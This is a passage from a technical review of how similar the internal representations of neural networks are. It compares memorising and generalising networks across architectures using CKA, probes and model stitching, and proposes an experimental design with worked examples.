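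### Where memorisation happens

Several results suggest that memorisation occurs in the later layers. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. The earlier training sped up learning on the new images in some settings, even after the researchers rescaled the weights to their original size, but slowed it in others. They attribute the benefit to the alignment of weights with the data and the harm to later layers that had specialised in the old labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy cite 2021 work by Stephenson and colleagues as further evidence of memorisation in the later layers.

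In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation in networks that were learning true labels. They gave each training image an additional random label and trained a linear classifier to predict it from a layer's activations, without letting this task influence the network. In a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, the classifier predicted almost none of the random labels from the first of 12 blocks and many more from the later ones. From the final layer, it predicted about 70% of them correctly, with 100,000 possible labels to choose from. A classifier trained on the activations of an untrained network failed to predict the random labels.

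This result resembles Ketha and Ramaswamy's reverse test and shows that generalising networks also develop features specific to individual images. It doesn't show that the early layers had lost those details. Becker and colleagues note that early activations still contain much information about each image, but not in a form the classifier could use to predict the labels.

The location of memorisation can also change. When Becker and colleagues penalised last-layer features that allowed the random labels to be predicted, the labels became harder to predict from that layer but easier to predict from blocks 2 to 6. They describe earlier work by Maini and colleagues (2023) as tracing memorisation to various layers and even to specific neurons. Memorisation in the later layers is therefore a tendency under ordinary training, and the evidence for it comes mostly from CNNs and a transformer. The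 MNIST relabelling results for MLPs are compatible with this tendency, but they come only from the best layer.

### From probes to similarity

Probes can work well on two networks even when their layers are not similar. In the earlier example with four inputs, a probe could recover both the true and the shuffled labels perfectly from either layer, yet the layers had a CKA of only 0.47. Likewise, probes could recover the classes equally well from the matched MLPs and CNNs even if the networks arrange the images differently. Ketha and Ramaswamy leave it to future work to measure how similar memorising and generalising networks are, and whether this differs between MLPs and CNNs.

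## Comparing representations across architecture families

The probe results did not show whether MLPs and CNNs arrange the same images in similar ways. Most studies of similarity across architectures compare CNNs with transformers, using networks trained without shuffled labels. Their findings differ on how much the architecture matters compared with how a network was trained.

### Groups of similar models

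Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, compared two CNNs, ResNet18 and ResNet50, with six transformers. The CNNs included untrained versions and versions trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Two of the transformers, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny, were small image classifiers. The others were DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, and the image encoders of CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA, which were trained on images paired with text.

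Sirikova and Chan computed CKA and a Procrustes similarity for each pair of models on 5,000 enlarged CIFAR-10 test images. The transformers formed a tight group and the CNNs a looser one, while similarity between the two groups was lower. Most of the models had been trained on other kinds of images, so the comparison also tested whether this pattern holds out of distribution. Sirikova and Chan conclude that architecture family is the main predictor of similarity.

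The comparison can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. ResNet50 and DINOv2, the example of low similarity across families, also differ in training objective and training data, while the example of high similarity within a family compares two small classifiers, ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny. The CNNs may be less similar to each other only because the group includes untrained networks and networks trained on CIFAR-10. The fairest comparison in the set is between the trained ResNets and the two small transformers, but it includes only a few pairs.

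In a further analysis of 21 pairs on ImageNetV2 images, CKA and Procrustes similarity differed by more than 0.15 for four pairs. Sirikova and Chan take this as a warning against relying on one measure. But the two scales are not equivalent, so a gap of this size does not show that the measures would rank the pairs differently.

Their comparison of outputs has a more serious weakness. For models with different architectures, they average each model's class probabilities over all images and measure the divergence between the averages. On a test set with ten equally large classes, a network that gives the correct class 100% for every image averages 10% per class, and so does a network that gives every class 10% for every image. The divergence between these two networks is zero, so this measure could miss the difference between a generalising and a memorising network.

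### Training objective and labels

Ciernik and colleagues, in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets using linear CKA, usually at a late layer. They grouped the models by training objective, training data, architecture and size. For three of the datasets, they also drew maps that placed models with similar CKA scores close together. Models trained on images and text formed clear groups, as did most of the self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. There was no obvious grouping by architecture or size.

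These models' training objectives were confounded with their training data, because only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets and no image-text model had trained on either of the two ImageNet collections. The maps also give only a visual impression of the groups. The main statistical result concerns whether the pairs of models that are most similar on one dataset are also the most similar on another. Pairwise similarities had an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets, and this consistency depended more on training objective than on architecture. But two architecture families could be consistently dissimilar, so this result does not show that architecture has little effect on similarity.

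The two studies are compatible if architecture matters most when the models in each family were also trained in similar ways. Neither study trained models that differed in only one factor.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested how the overlap between two networks' tasks affects their similarity. They made images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour, then trained pairs of ResNet18 networks on the same images, varying how much their tasks overlapped. In one pair, one network learned the eight shapes and the other learned the ten digits. In other pairs, both networks learned combinations such as shape and digit or shape and colour, and in the last pair, both learned all three features. CKA tended to rise with task overlap.

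Labels can therefore change similarity even when the images and the architecture stay the same. The number of classes also rose, from eight and ten to 800 for each network, so overlap may not explain the whole trend. Li and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture, to avoid another confounder, and all their labels described something visible in the image.

*The Geometry of Self-supervised Learning Models and its Impact on Transfer Learning* (2022) compared a ResNet50 with a small vision transformer that had a similar number of parameters, both trained without labels. Before training, the ResNet50 represented all images almost alike, while the transformer spread them out. After training, the two had similar representations, although the transformer separated the classes better.

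### Robust networks and inverted images

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Robust training includes such altered images in the training data. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. They also argued that ordinary comparisons overestimate similarity, because when features occur together in an image, networks that use different features can look similar.

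Their remedy was to compare networks on inverted images. To make one, researchers start with an image from a different class and adjust its pixels until a network's last hidden layer responds almost as it does to a chosen target image. The result should contain the target's features that this network uses, without the others that usually appear with them. If a network recognises dogs by their fur alone, its inverted image needs fur but no ears. A second network that relies on ears would represent the inverted image differently from the target. Similarity across architectures was much lower on inverted images than on ordinary ones.

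In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the comparison with seven CNN designs and four similarity measures, including CKA and Procrustes. For networks trained on ImageNet, similarity on ordinary images rose with robustness under all four measures. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it rose significantly only under the measure based on nearest neighbours. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness for all three datasets.

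Differences in accuracy may have affected the CIFAR-10 result. The seven architectures ranged in accuracy from 81% to 94% after ordinary training, but from 57% to 86% at the highest level of robustness. The range also roughly doubled on ImageNet, where similarity rose, so differences in accuracy cannot fully explain the CIFAR-10 result.

Robust networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often, even where their last hidden layers had become more similar. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the output layers of robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, most pairs of networks agreed more often. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the original output layers.

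Robust training limits which solutions a network can learn, and on ImageNet this seems to make the representations of different CNN architectures more similar. Shuffled labels may have the opposite effect if they allow more solutions than true labels do. These experiments included no memorising networks or MLPs, so we cannot infer the size of that effect from them.

### The same depth in different architectures

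Architecture can affect representations more at some depths than at others. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared every layer of several vision transformers with every layer of several ResNets, mostly after training on about 300 million images. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's highest layers were unlike any ResNet layer, probably because they mainly process a separate element that collects information for the classification.

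The researchers also examined why the lower layers differ. In a transformer, some attention heads combine information from nearby image patches and others from distant ones. The researchers grouped the heads in the first block by this distance and compared each group with the lower ResNet layers. CKA fell steadily as the distance increased. A first-layer unit in an MLP receives the whole image, so this result gives some reason to expect low similarity between the first layers of MLPs and CNNs.

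The correspondence between layers also depends on the training data, so no fixed rule determines which layer of one architecture to compare with which layer of another. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues found that large transformers trained only on ImageNet did not learn to use nearby patches in their lower layers. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) reports that a transformer trained on little data needs more layers to reach representations like those of a ResNet.

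*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) compared models that process both images and text. CKA between different models' image representations depended strongly on architecture in shallow layers and was much higher in deep layers. This differs from the 2021 result, in which the transformer's highest layers were the least like the ResNet's, but the deep layers of the newer models have also combined the images with text.

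Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, trained MLPs, VGGs and ResNets on true labels and tracked debiased CKA between each layer and the next. They wanted to find the point where a network has extracted the features it needs, so that they could replace the remaining layers with a small classifier. CKA was often high throughout the network. Its lowest value consistently coincided with the point their main method chose only in the ResNets. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, for example, CKA was lowest at layers 6 and 7, and the chosen point averaged 7.4 over repeated runs.

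This difference between families partly reflects how the experiment defined a layer. Each step in the ResNets covered a whole residual block, so representations could change more in one step than across a single MLP or VGG layer. The experiment also compared layers only within the same network, so it provides no similarity score between an MLP and a CNN.

Sciandra and colleagues' main method is more useful for matching depths. For every layer, they divided the variance within image classes by the variance between them. When they plotted this ratio against the share of the network's parameters used up to that layer, the curves grouped by architecture family and peaked at about the same share within each family. The halfway points of an MLP and a CNN may therefore be different stages of processing.

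### Obstacles to comparing an MLP with a CNN

Before comparing a convolutional layer with an MLP layer, researchers must decide whether to flatten the convolutional layer or average each filter's output over all image positions. The choice can determine the result. Suppose a convolutional layer has two filters and two positions, left and right. The first filter outputs 1 on the left and 0 on the right for images A and B, and the reverse for images C and D. The second outputs 1 at both positions for A and C, and 0 at both for B and D. An MLP layer has one unit, which outputs 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. The linear CKA between the two layers is about 0.71 if the convolutional layer is flattened and 0 if its filters are averaged.

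With $u=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $v=(1,-1,1,-1)$, the centred Gram matrices are

$$K_{\text{flat}}=\tfrac12uu^{\mathsf T}+\tfrac12vv^{\mathsf T},\qquad K_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac14vv^{\mathsf T},\qquad L_{\text{MLP}}=uu^{\mathsf T}.$$

CKA between the MLP layer and the flattened CNN layer is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. If the CNN layer is averaged instead of flattened, CKA is 0, because the first filter has the same average for every image.

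CKA is insensitive to image layout even when activations are flattened, because it ignores the order of units and flattening turns each position into another set of columns. Rearranging the positions in the same way for every image gives a CKA of 1 between the original and rearranged layers. A following fully connected layer could use the rearranged activations equally well after reordering its weights, but a convolutional layer could not because its filters combine neighbouring positions. A high CKA score between an MLP and a CNN therefore does not show that the MLP has anything like the CNN's spatial organisation.

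Comparing positions separately can recover some of this information. Raghu and colleagues (2021) computed CKA between the activations at one position of the last block and each patch of the input image. A transformer's activations were most similar to the patch at the same position, while a ResNet's were about equally similar to patches across a broad area. An MLP layer has no positions, so researchers could only compare the whole layer with each patch.

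Unequal widths cause a different problem. CKA and Procrustes distance can both handle them, for example by adding columns of zeros to the narrower layer for Procrustes, but finite-sample bias can make the families look different when they are not. Take an MLP layer with 1,024 units and a convolutional layer with 64 filters on a 32-by-32 grid, which has 65,536 columns when flattened. If the activations were independent random noise on 2,500 images, the approximate formula for chance similarity would give these uncorrected CKA values:

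| Pair | Chance CKA |
|---|---|
| MLP and MLP | 0.29 |
| CNN and CNN | 0.96 |
| MLP and CNN | 0.53 |

The average score within a family is 0.63, which is 0.10 higher than the score across families, even though the layers have nothing in common. This gap always appears when the two families have different chance levels, because the chance level across families is the geometric mean of those two levels, which is lower than their arithmetic mean. Debiased CKA avoids this error, which would be smaller for trained layers because their effective dimensions are usually lower, but could differ between true and shuffled labels.

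When networks differ in depth, it is also unclear which layers to compare. Reporting only the best match favours deeper networks, while pairing layers at the same relative depth may compare different stages of processing. It is safer to choose a few layers in advance and also publish the scores for all the others.

Test accuracy is the hardest factor to match. On CIFAR-10, MLPs generalise much worse than CNNs when trained on true labels, but both perform at chance when trained on fully random ones. An effect of unequal accuracy on similarity could therefore be mistaken for an effect of architecture that disappears when the labels are random. Ciernik and colleagues found that pairs of models with a larger accuracy gap had clearly lower CKA on single-domain datasets, such as flowers, but that the relationship was weak on ImageNet. Its strength for MLPs and CNNs on CIFAR-10 is unknown.

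### A two-by-two design

An experiment that isolates the effect of architecture would cross two architectures with two kinds of labels, giving four groups: generalising MLPs, memorising MLPs, generalising CNNs and memorising CNNs.

MNIST would be a good starting point because both families reached high accuracy on it in Ketha and Ramaswamy's experiments. Adding CIFAR-10 would show whether the result extends to photographs, but accuracy would have to be matched in another way. One option is to rearrange the pixels of every image in the same way. This removes much of the CNN's advantage without affecting what an MLP can learn, since the MLP's architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

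Both networks should end in the same fully connected layers, so that their last hidden layers have equal widths and no spatial positions. Researchers then don't have to choose between flattening and averaging over positions at that depth. For the earlier convolutional layers, they should report results from both methods.

Each group needs several networks trained from different random initialisations. With ten networks per group, there are 45 pairs of MLPs, 45 pairs of CNNs and 100 mixed pairs for each kind of label. The MLPs and CNNs must use the same shuffled labels, or the mixed pairs would differ in their labels as well as their architecture. Repeating the experiment with several shuffles would show whether the result depends on a particular one. It would also allow comparisons between networks trained on different shuffles, which the 2018 experiment lacked.

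All networks should fit their training labels equally well, for example to at least 99%, with the same optimiser and stopping rule. Some networks may not reach this level; Ketha and Ramaswamy's small CNN, for instance, failed to fit fully random CIFAR-10 labels. Researchers should also record the training loss, because two networks can fit 99% of the labels with very different confidence.

The main comparison should use held-out images, because training networks on the same shuffled labels raises their similarity on the training images. Scores on the training images are still useful for studying the memorised labels, but researchers should report them separately.

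Untrained MLPs and CNNs would provide a baseline, which can be high. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) studied a CNN for satellite radar images and found that an untrained network already had a CKA of 0.64 to 0.70 with the fully trained one on three datasets. Training on more data raised this only to between 0.83 and 0.88. The paper attributes the baseline to the convolutional design, but it has no untrained network of another design for comparison, so the similarity of the images is an equally plausible cause.

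### Measuring the architecture effect

Let $S_{MM}$ be the average debiased CKA between two MLPs, $S_{CC}$ the average between two CNNs, and $S_{MC}$ the average between an MLP and a CNN. All three come from networks trained on the same labels. The architecture effect is the similarity within families minus the similarity across them:

$$A=\frac{S_{MM}+S_{CC}}{2}-S_{MC}.$$

This difference has a simple geometric meaning. CKA is the inner product of two Gram matrices after centring them and scaling them to length 1. Let $\mu_M$ be the average of these scaled matrices over all random starts of the MLP, and $\mu_C$ the average for the CNN. For networks with independent random starts, the expected scores are

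$$S_{MM}=\|\mu_M\|^2,\qquad S_{CC}=\|\mu_C\|^2,\qquad S_{MC}=\langle\mu_M,\mu_C\rangle,$$

so $A=\tfrac12\|\mu_M-\mu_C\|^2$. The architecture effect is half the squared distance between the two families' average arrangements of the images. The same algebra applies to debiased CKA, which uses corrected matrices.

The distance can shrink for an uninteresting reason. If memorising networks vary more between random starts, both averages become shorter and move closer to zero, and therefore closer to each other. Researchers should thus also report the cosine between the averages, which does not depend on their lengths:

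$$R=\frac{S_{MC}}{\sqrt{S_{MM}\,S_{CC}}}.$$

$R$ is 1 if the two averages have the same direction, and falls as the architectures produce increasingly different arrangements. It becomes unreliable when the similarity within either family is close to zero.

The following numbers are invented. They represent debiased CKA at the last hidden layer on held-out images.

| Networks (invented scores) | $S_{MM}$ | $S_{CC}$ | $S_{MC}$ | $A$ | $R$ |
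|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| True labels | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

For true labels, $A=(0.70+0.80)/2-0.55=0.20$. For shuffled labels, $A=(0.30+0.40)/2-0.20=0.15$. The drop in $A$ suggests that architecture matters slightly less for memorising networks, while the drop in $R$ from 0.73 to 0.58 suggests that it matters more. In this example, $A$ is smaller for shuffled labels only because memorising networks are less similar even to others of their own family. Reporting only $A$ would lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the two architectures produce different arrangements.

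The error bars must reflect the number of networks, since the 190 pairs in each label condition come from only 20 networks. Researchers can resample whole networks with replacement, leave out any pair that compares a network with itself, and recompute $A$ and $R$ for each resample.

The same networks can show whether shuffled labels change MLPs and CNNs in the same way. At each layer of each architecture, researchers would average the similarity within the generalising group and within the memorising group, then subtract the similarity between the two groups. If shuffled labels affect MLPs from the first layer but CNNs only in later layers, this would support the argument that a CNN's small first-layer filters receive too little of the image for the labels to matter.

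## Stitching one network's layers into another

Stitching tests whether a layer in one network could replace a layer in another. A similarity score cannot show this, because it only compares how the two layers arrange images. Researchers cut two trained networks at a chosen layer and connect the lower layers of one, the sender, to the upper layers of the other, the receiver, through a small joining layer. They train only the joining layer. If the hybrid network classifies images about as well as the receiver did, the receiver's upper layers can use the output of the sender's lower layers. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and in 2021 two groups adapted it to measure similarity.

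### The stitching penalty

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the penalty for stitching a sender $B$ into a receiver $A$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s\in\mathcal S}L(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell})-L(A).$$

Here $B_{\le\ell}$ is the sender's layers up to $\ell$, $A_{>\ell}$ is the receiver's layers above it, $\mathcal S$ is the set of permitted joining layers and $L$ is the test error. In practice, researchers train the joining layer on the training images and measure the error on the test images. A penalty of 3 percentage points means swapping in the sender's layers lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. A negative penalty means the hybrid outperforms the receiver. Unlike CKA, the penalty can change when the two networks swap roles.

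The joining layer must be simple because a powerful one could learn the task itself, and the hybrid would then succeed with almost any sender. For CNNs, Bansal and colleagues used a 1-by-1 convolution, which takes weighted sums of the sender's filter outputs at each image position. Between two layers of 64 filters, it has only 4,160 parameters. It also cannot move information between positions, so reordering them can change the penalty even though it does not change CKA.

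To check that the joining layer was not responsible for the stitched network's performance, Bansal and colleagues also used untrained senders. The penalty was high, especially in the deeper layers. When they instead retrained all the layers above the cut, trained and random senders could give similar results. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning.

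### Low penalties despite low CKA

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random initialisations. The architectures included ResNet18 at three widths, a 164-layer ResNet, a plain CNN and a Vision Transformer. Stitching added at most about 3 percentage points of error at every point where the networks were joined. The result was similar when the two networks were trained on separate sets of images.

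They then stitched self-supervised ResNet50 networks into a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet labels. In the self-supervised networks, labels were used only to train the final linear classifier. Stitching increased the error by at most about 5 percentage points.

CKA gave less consistent results than stitching. For a self-supervised and a supervised ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues report that CKA can even be close to 0 for networks that differ only in their random initialisation. They prefer stitching partly because its results agree better with the intuition that good networks learn similar representations. But the experiments were supposed to test that intuition, so it cannot also be evidence that stitching is the better measure.

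Stitching can show that one representation is more useful than another. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000 when stitched into it, whereas CKA could only show that the layers were different.

### A thousand useless coordinates

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a thought experiment that adds 1,000 columns of random numbers to a layer's activation matrix. The extended layer still contains all the original activations, and a joining layer can ignore the new columns by giving them zero weight. But CKA between the original and extended layers falls.

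How far it falls depends on the strength of the noise. Suppose the original layer has variance 1 along each of ten directions, and each random column has variance $\sigma^2$. With unlimited inputs, the noise adds nothing to the numerator of CKA but increases the denominator, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{10}{10+1000\,\sigma^4}}.$$

If $\sigma^2=1$, CKA drops to 0.10. If $\sigma^2=0.01$, the random columns together have as much variance as the original layer, but CKA is still 0.995 because no single noise direction is strong. The example shows that irrelevant features can affect CKA, but only when they are strong enough.

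The task determines which features are useless. When a generalising network is the receiver and the joining layer is trained on true labels, any shuffled labels stored in the sender are as irrelevant as the random columns. A low penalty would then show that the sender preserves enough information for the receiver to recognise the true classes, but not that the two networks have the same features.

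### Joining layers that learn the task

A joining layer can succeed without reproducing the activations the receiver normally gets. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of fitting this layer. Direct matching uses least squares to map the sender's activations as closely as possible to the receiver's. Task training adjusts the layer to make the hybrid produce the right outputs, without requiring the activations to match.

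Task training worked well in all three CNN designs tested. Even at the worst cut in a 20-layer ResNet, the stitched network kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching did well at many cuts but failed badly at others, because a small error in a direction that matters to the upper layers can change the output.

Csiszárik and colleagues also measured CKA between the joining layer's output and the receiver's normal activations. In one CNN, they started with the joining layer from the direct match and then trained it on the task, which improved the hybrid's performance but lowered CKA. They then stitched a network to itself and penalised CKA during training. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, which agrees with Davari and colleagues' finding that CKA can change without affecting behaviour.

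Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found another reason for doubt. In small ResNets, they could connect a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver and still get high accuracy. The hybrid network then runs the image through some stages twice. They suspected that the joining layer was producing different activations that happened to give the right answer.

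Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this suspicion with ten ResNet18 networks and ten small Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They first checked whether each measure rated a layer as most similar to itself, then repeated the layer-matching test between networks. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. Guessing would give 12.5% for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers.

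| Measure | ResNet18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet18, different networks | Transformer, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| Stitching, task training | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |

With task training, replacing a layer with a different layer of the same network often gave a better stitching score than replacing it with itself. This is hard to reconcile with any ordinary notion of similarity.

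Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a given layer normally produces. In most cases, the detectors could almost perfectly separate the task-trained joining layer's output from the receiver's normal activations. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the joining layer had started as the identity map. Direct matching gave high accuracy only when the detectors classified its output as normal.

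Direct matching also did well on tests modelled on those of Ding and colleagues. When Balogh and Jelasity removed directions from the layers of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, direct matching had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the loss of probe accuracy, compared with 0.72 for CKA. They recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing outputs, but it identified few corresponding layers in the transformers.

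### Networks that use different information

Task-trained stitching can also succeed when the sender and the receiver rely on different features of the image. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, put MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one ResNet18 to recognise the digit regardless of colour and another to recognise the colour regardless of the digit. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always had the same colour. At every cut, the hybrid was more accurate on these images than the original digit network.

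The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore trained the sender, and trained and tested the joining layer, on plain coloured images with no digits. The receiver had learned only greyscale digits, on which it was 99.0% accurate. The hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every cut. This design rules out leaked digit shapes but departs from the usual method, because the hybrid no longer performs the receiver's original task.

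They also replaced the sender with random numbers, drawing one random vector for each class and making thousands of noisy copies of it. In addition, they stitched together ResNet50 networks trained on different tasks, including one that identified birds from pictures of the sound frequencies in their songs. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on the sender's kind of input. The last column gives the receiver's own accuracy on its usual task, except in the first row, where it is for ordinary ImageNet images.

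| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into stylised ImageNet | 58.39 | 61.53 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylised ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.61 | 17.60 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.40 | 25.00 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| Random clusters into ImageNet | 4.77 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |

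Stylised ImageNet replaces the textures in photographs with those of other images, so a network trained on it has to rely more on shape. Stitching the stylised network into the ordinary one failed, which shows that stitching does not work for every pair of networks. But the failure is hard to interpret because the stylised network was less accurate to begin with, and a longer search might have found a better joining layer.

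Smith and colleagues think many of their stitches worked because the sender had already separated the classes into tight clusters. When they added more noise to the random clusters, the hybrid's accuracy fell. Geometry also supports this explanation, since in nine or more dimensions an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) can move ten points in general position to any other ten points. If each class forms a tight cluster, the joining layer can therefore move every cluster to a position that the receiver assigns to some class, whatever the clusters represent. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself and trained the joining layer to turn each digit into the next one. The same argument explains why this worked best in the later layers, where one would expect the tightest clusters.

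### Training the joining layer on inverted images

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) accept the criticism and propose a remedy in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They train the joining layer on inverted images like those Jones and colleagues used for robust networks, but they start from random pixels and match the sender's response at the cut. The target for each image is the receiver's response to it. If the receiver relies on features that the sender ignores, these targets are misleading, so the joining layer learns a poor correspondence and the hybrid disagrees with the receiver on ordinary test images.

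Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same receiver, a ResNet18 they had trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random start, a self-supervised network and a network that had learned to predict each image's class from coloured pixels added to it. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four. With inverted images, agreement for the network that used coloured pixels quickly fell to chance, while agreement for the other three fell less. The correction did not help when the joining layer was trained on the true labels, because those labels did not depend on the receiver.

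The method also revealed differences between ordinary and adversarially trained networks that standard stitching had missed. Two adversarially trained networks were more compatible with each other than any other pair was. The main conclusions held for VGG16 and two sizes of Vision Transformer.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard exists for how similar two networks are, and none of their training targets was best for every architecture. Inverted images may also look nothing like photographs, so two networks could respond differently to them even if they use the same features in ordinary images. This could explain part of the lower agreement between networks that differed only in their random initialisation.

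### Transferring activations between language models

Architecture can also limit what one network can use from another. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested this with four small language models. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral process text from left to right, so each word's activations depend only on that word and the ones before it. The part of FLAN-T5 used in the study also takes later words into account.

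In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 between pairs of the three left-to-right models and 0.01 to 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. A measure based on nearest neighbours did not separate these two groups of pairs. CKA may also be unreliable here, because it was above 0.8 between untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 but below 0.02 between the trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this reversal to a few very large activations.

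A small network then learned to convert one model's activations into another's. It was tested on 20 new questions, and a conversion succeeded if the result was closer to the target model's own activations for that question than to its activations for any of the other 19. Conversion between left-to-right models succeeded for 45% to 50% of the questions, compared with 5% by chance. Conversion from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 succeeded for only 5%.

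The final test is closer to stitching. Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the converted activations into the target model while it generated text, then checked whether the text could be matched to the original question.

| Transfer | Matched question (%) | Control with another question's activations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0.0 | 3.3 |

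Even the successful transfer usually produced text on a related theme rather than the right answer. Activations that match well can therefore fail to have the expected effect in another model.

This is weak evidence about architecture. The positive result rests on seven successes in 30 trials, with a corrected $p$-value of 0.047. The 30 trials came from only ten questions, so they were not fully independent. AI agents did much of the work, including the coding and statistical analysis, under the direction of a single author. The models also differed in size and training. Both failures involved Mistral, which belongs to the same broad family as the other two models.

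### Stitching memorising networks

Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 10%, 50% or 100% random labels, then stitched their lower layers into a generalising network trained on the true labels. The first half of the layers worked about as well as the generalising network's own when 10% or 50% of the labels were random, but not when all of them were.

The result for partly random labels agrees with Ketha and Ramaswamy's finding that memorising networks retain information about the true classes. The result for fully random labels suggests that early layers can differ in usefulness even though earlier CKA and PWCCA comparisons found them similar. However, those comparisons used other CNNs, and the main text of the stitching paper does not state how well the networks had fitted their random labels. Showing whether training on random labels made the early layers more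 or less useful would also require comparing the penalty at each layer with that of an untrained sender.

None of these stitching studies connected two memorising networks. An experiment could do so by training two networks on the same shuffled labels, then training the joining layer on those labels too. The joining layer has 4,160 parameters of 32 bits each, so it can hold about 133,000 bits, fewer than the 166,000 needed to specify 50,000 random labels in ten classes. It could not memorise the labels on its own, so success would have to depend on what the two networks had stored. Success near the output would still mean little, because both networks have separated the shuffled classes there. Stitching at earlier layers would be more informative, especially with inverted images.

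None of the studies connected an MLP to a CNN either. An MLP layer has no image positions, so a 1-by-1 convolution cannot join it to a convolutional layer. A fully connected joining layer from 2,048 MLP units to 64 filters on an 8-by-8 grid would need about 8.4 million weights, more than Ketha and Ramaswamy's entire CIFAR-10 MLP, and the joining layer could learn much of the task itself. Researchers could avoid this by stitching at the shared fully connected layers of the two-by-two design, if those layers are narrow. However, a low penalty at that depth might again reflect only well-separated classes.

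## Networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers could not independently establish whether any two of the image networks compared so far shared a mechanism. They can do so for some much simpler networks, by writing down every solution to a task or reconstructing the algorithm a network learned. These examples include MLPs and small transformers but no CNNs trained on photographs, so they show what similarity scores can miss, but not how often the scores miss it in image networks.

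### Linear networks with the same function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed linear networks with one hidden layer. The input weights $W_1$ turn an input $x$ into hidden activations $W_1x$, and the output weights $W_2$ turn these into the output $W_2W_1x$. The weights affect the output only through their product $W_2W_1$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the weights $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$ have the same product, so $Q$ can stretch the hidden activations in any direction without changing the output.

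The hidden layer can also contain features that do not affect the output. This example uses the four inputs from the first worked example, and each network receives two values for each input, the true class $u$ and the shuffled label $v$.

| Network | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output | CKA with A | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $u$ | 0 | unit 1, which gives $u$ | 1 | 2 |
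| B | $0.6u$ | $0.8u$ | 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2, which gives $u$ | 1 | 2 |
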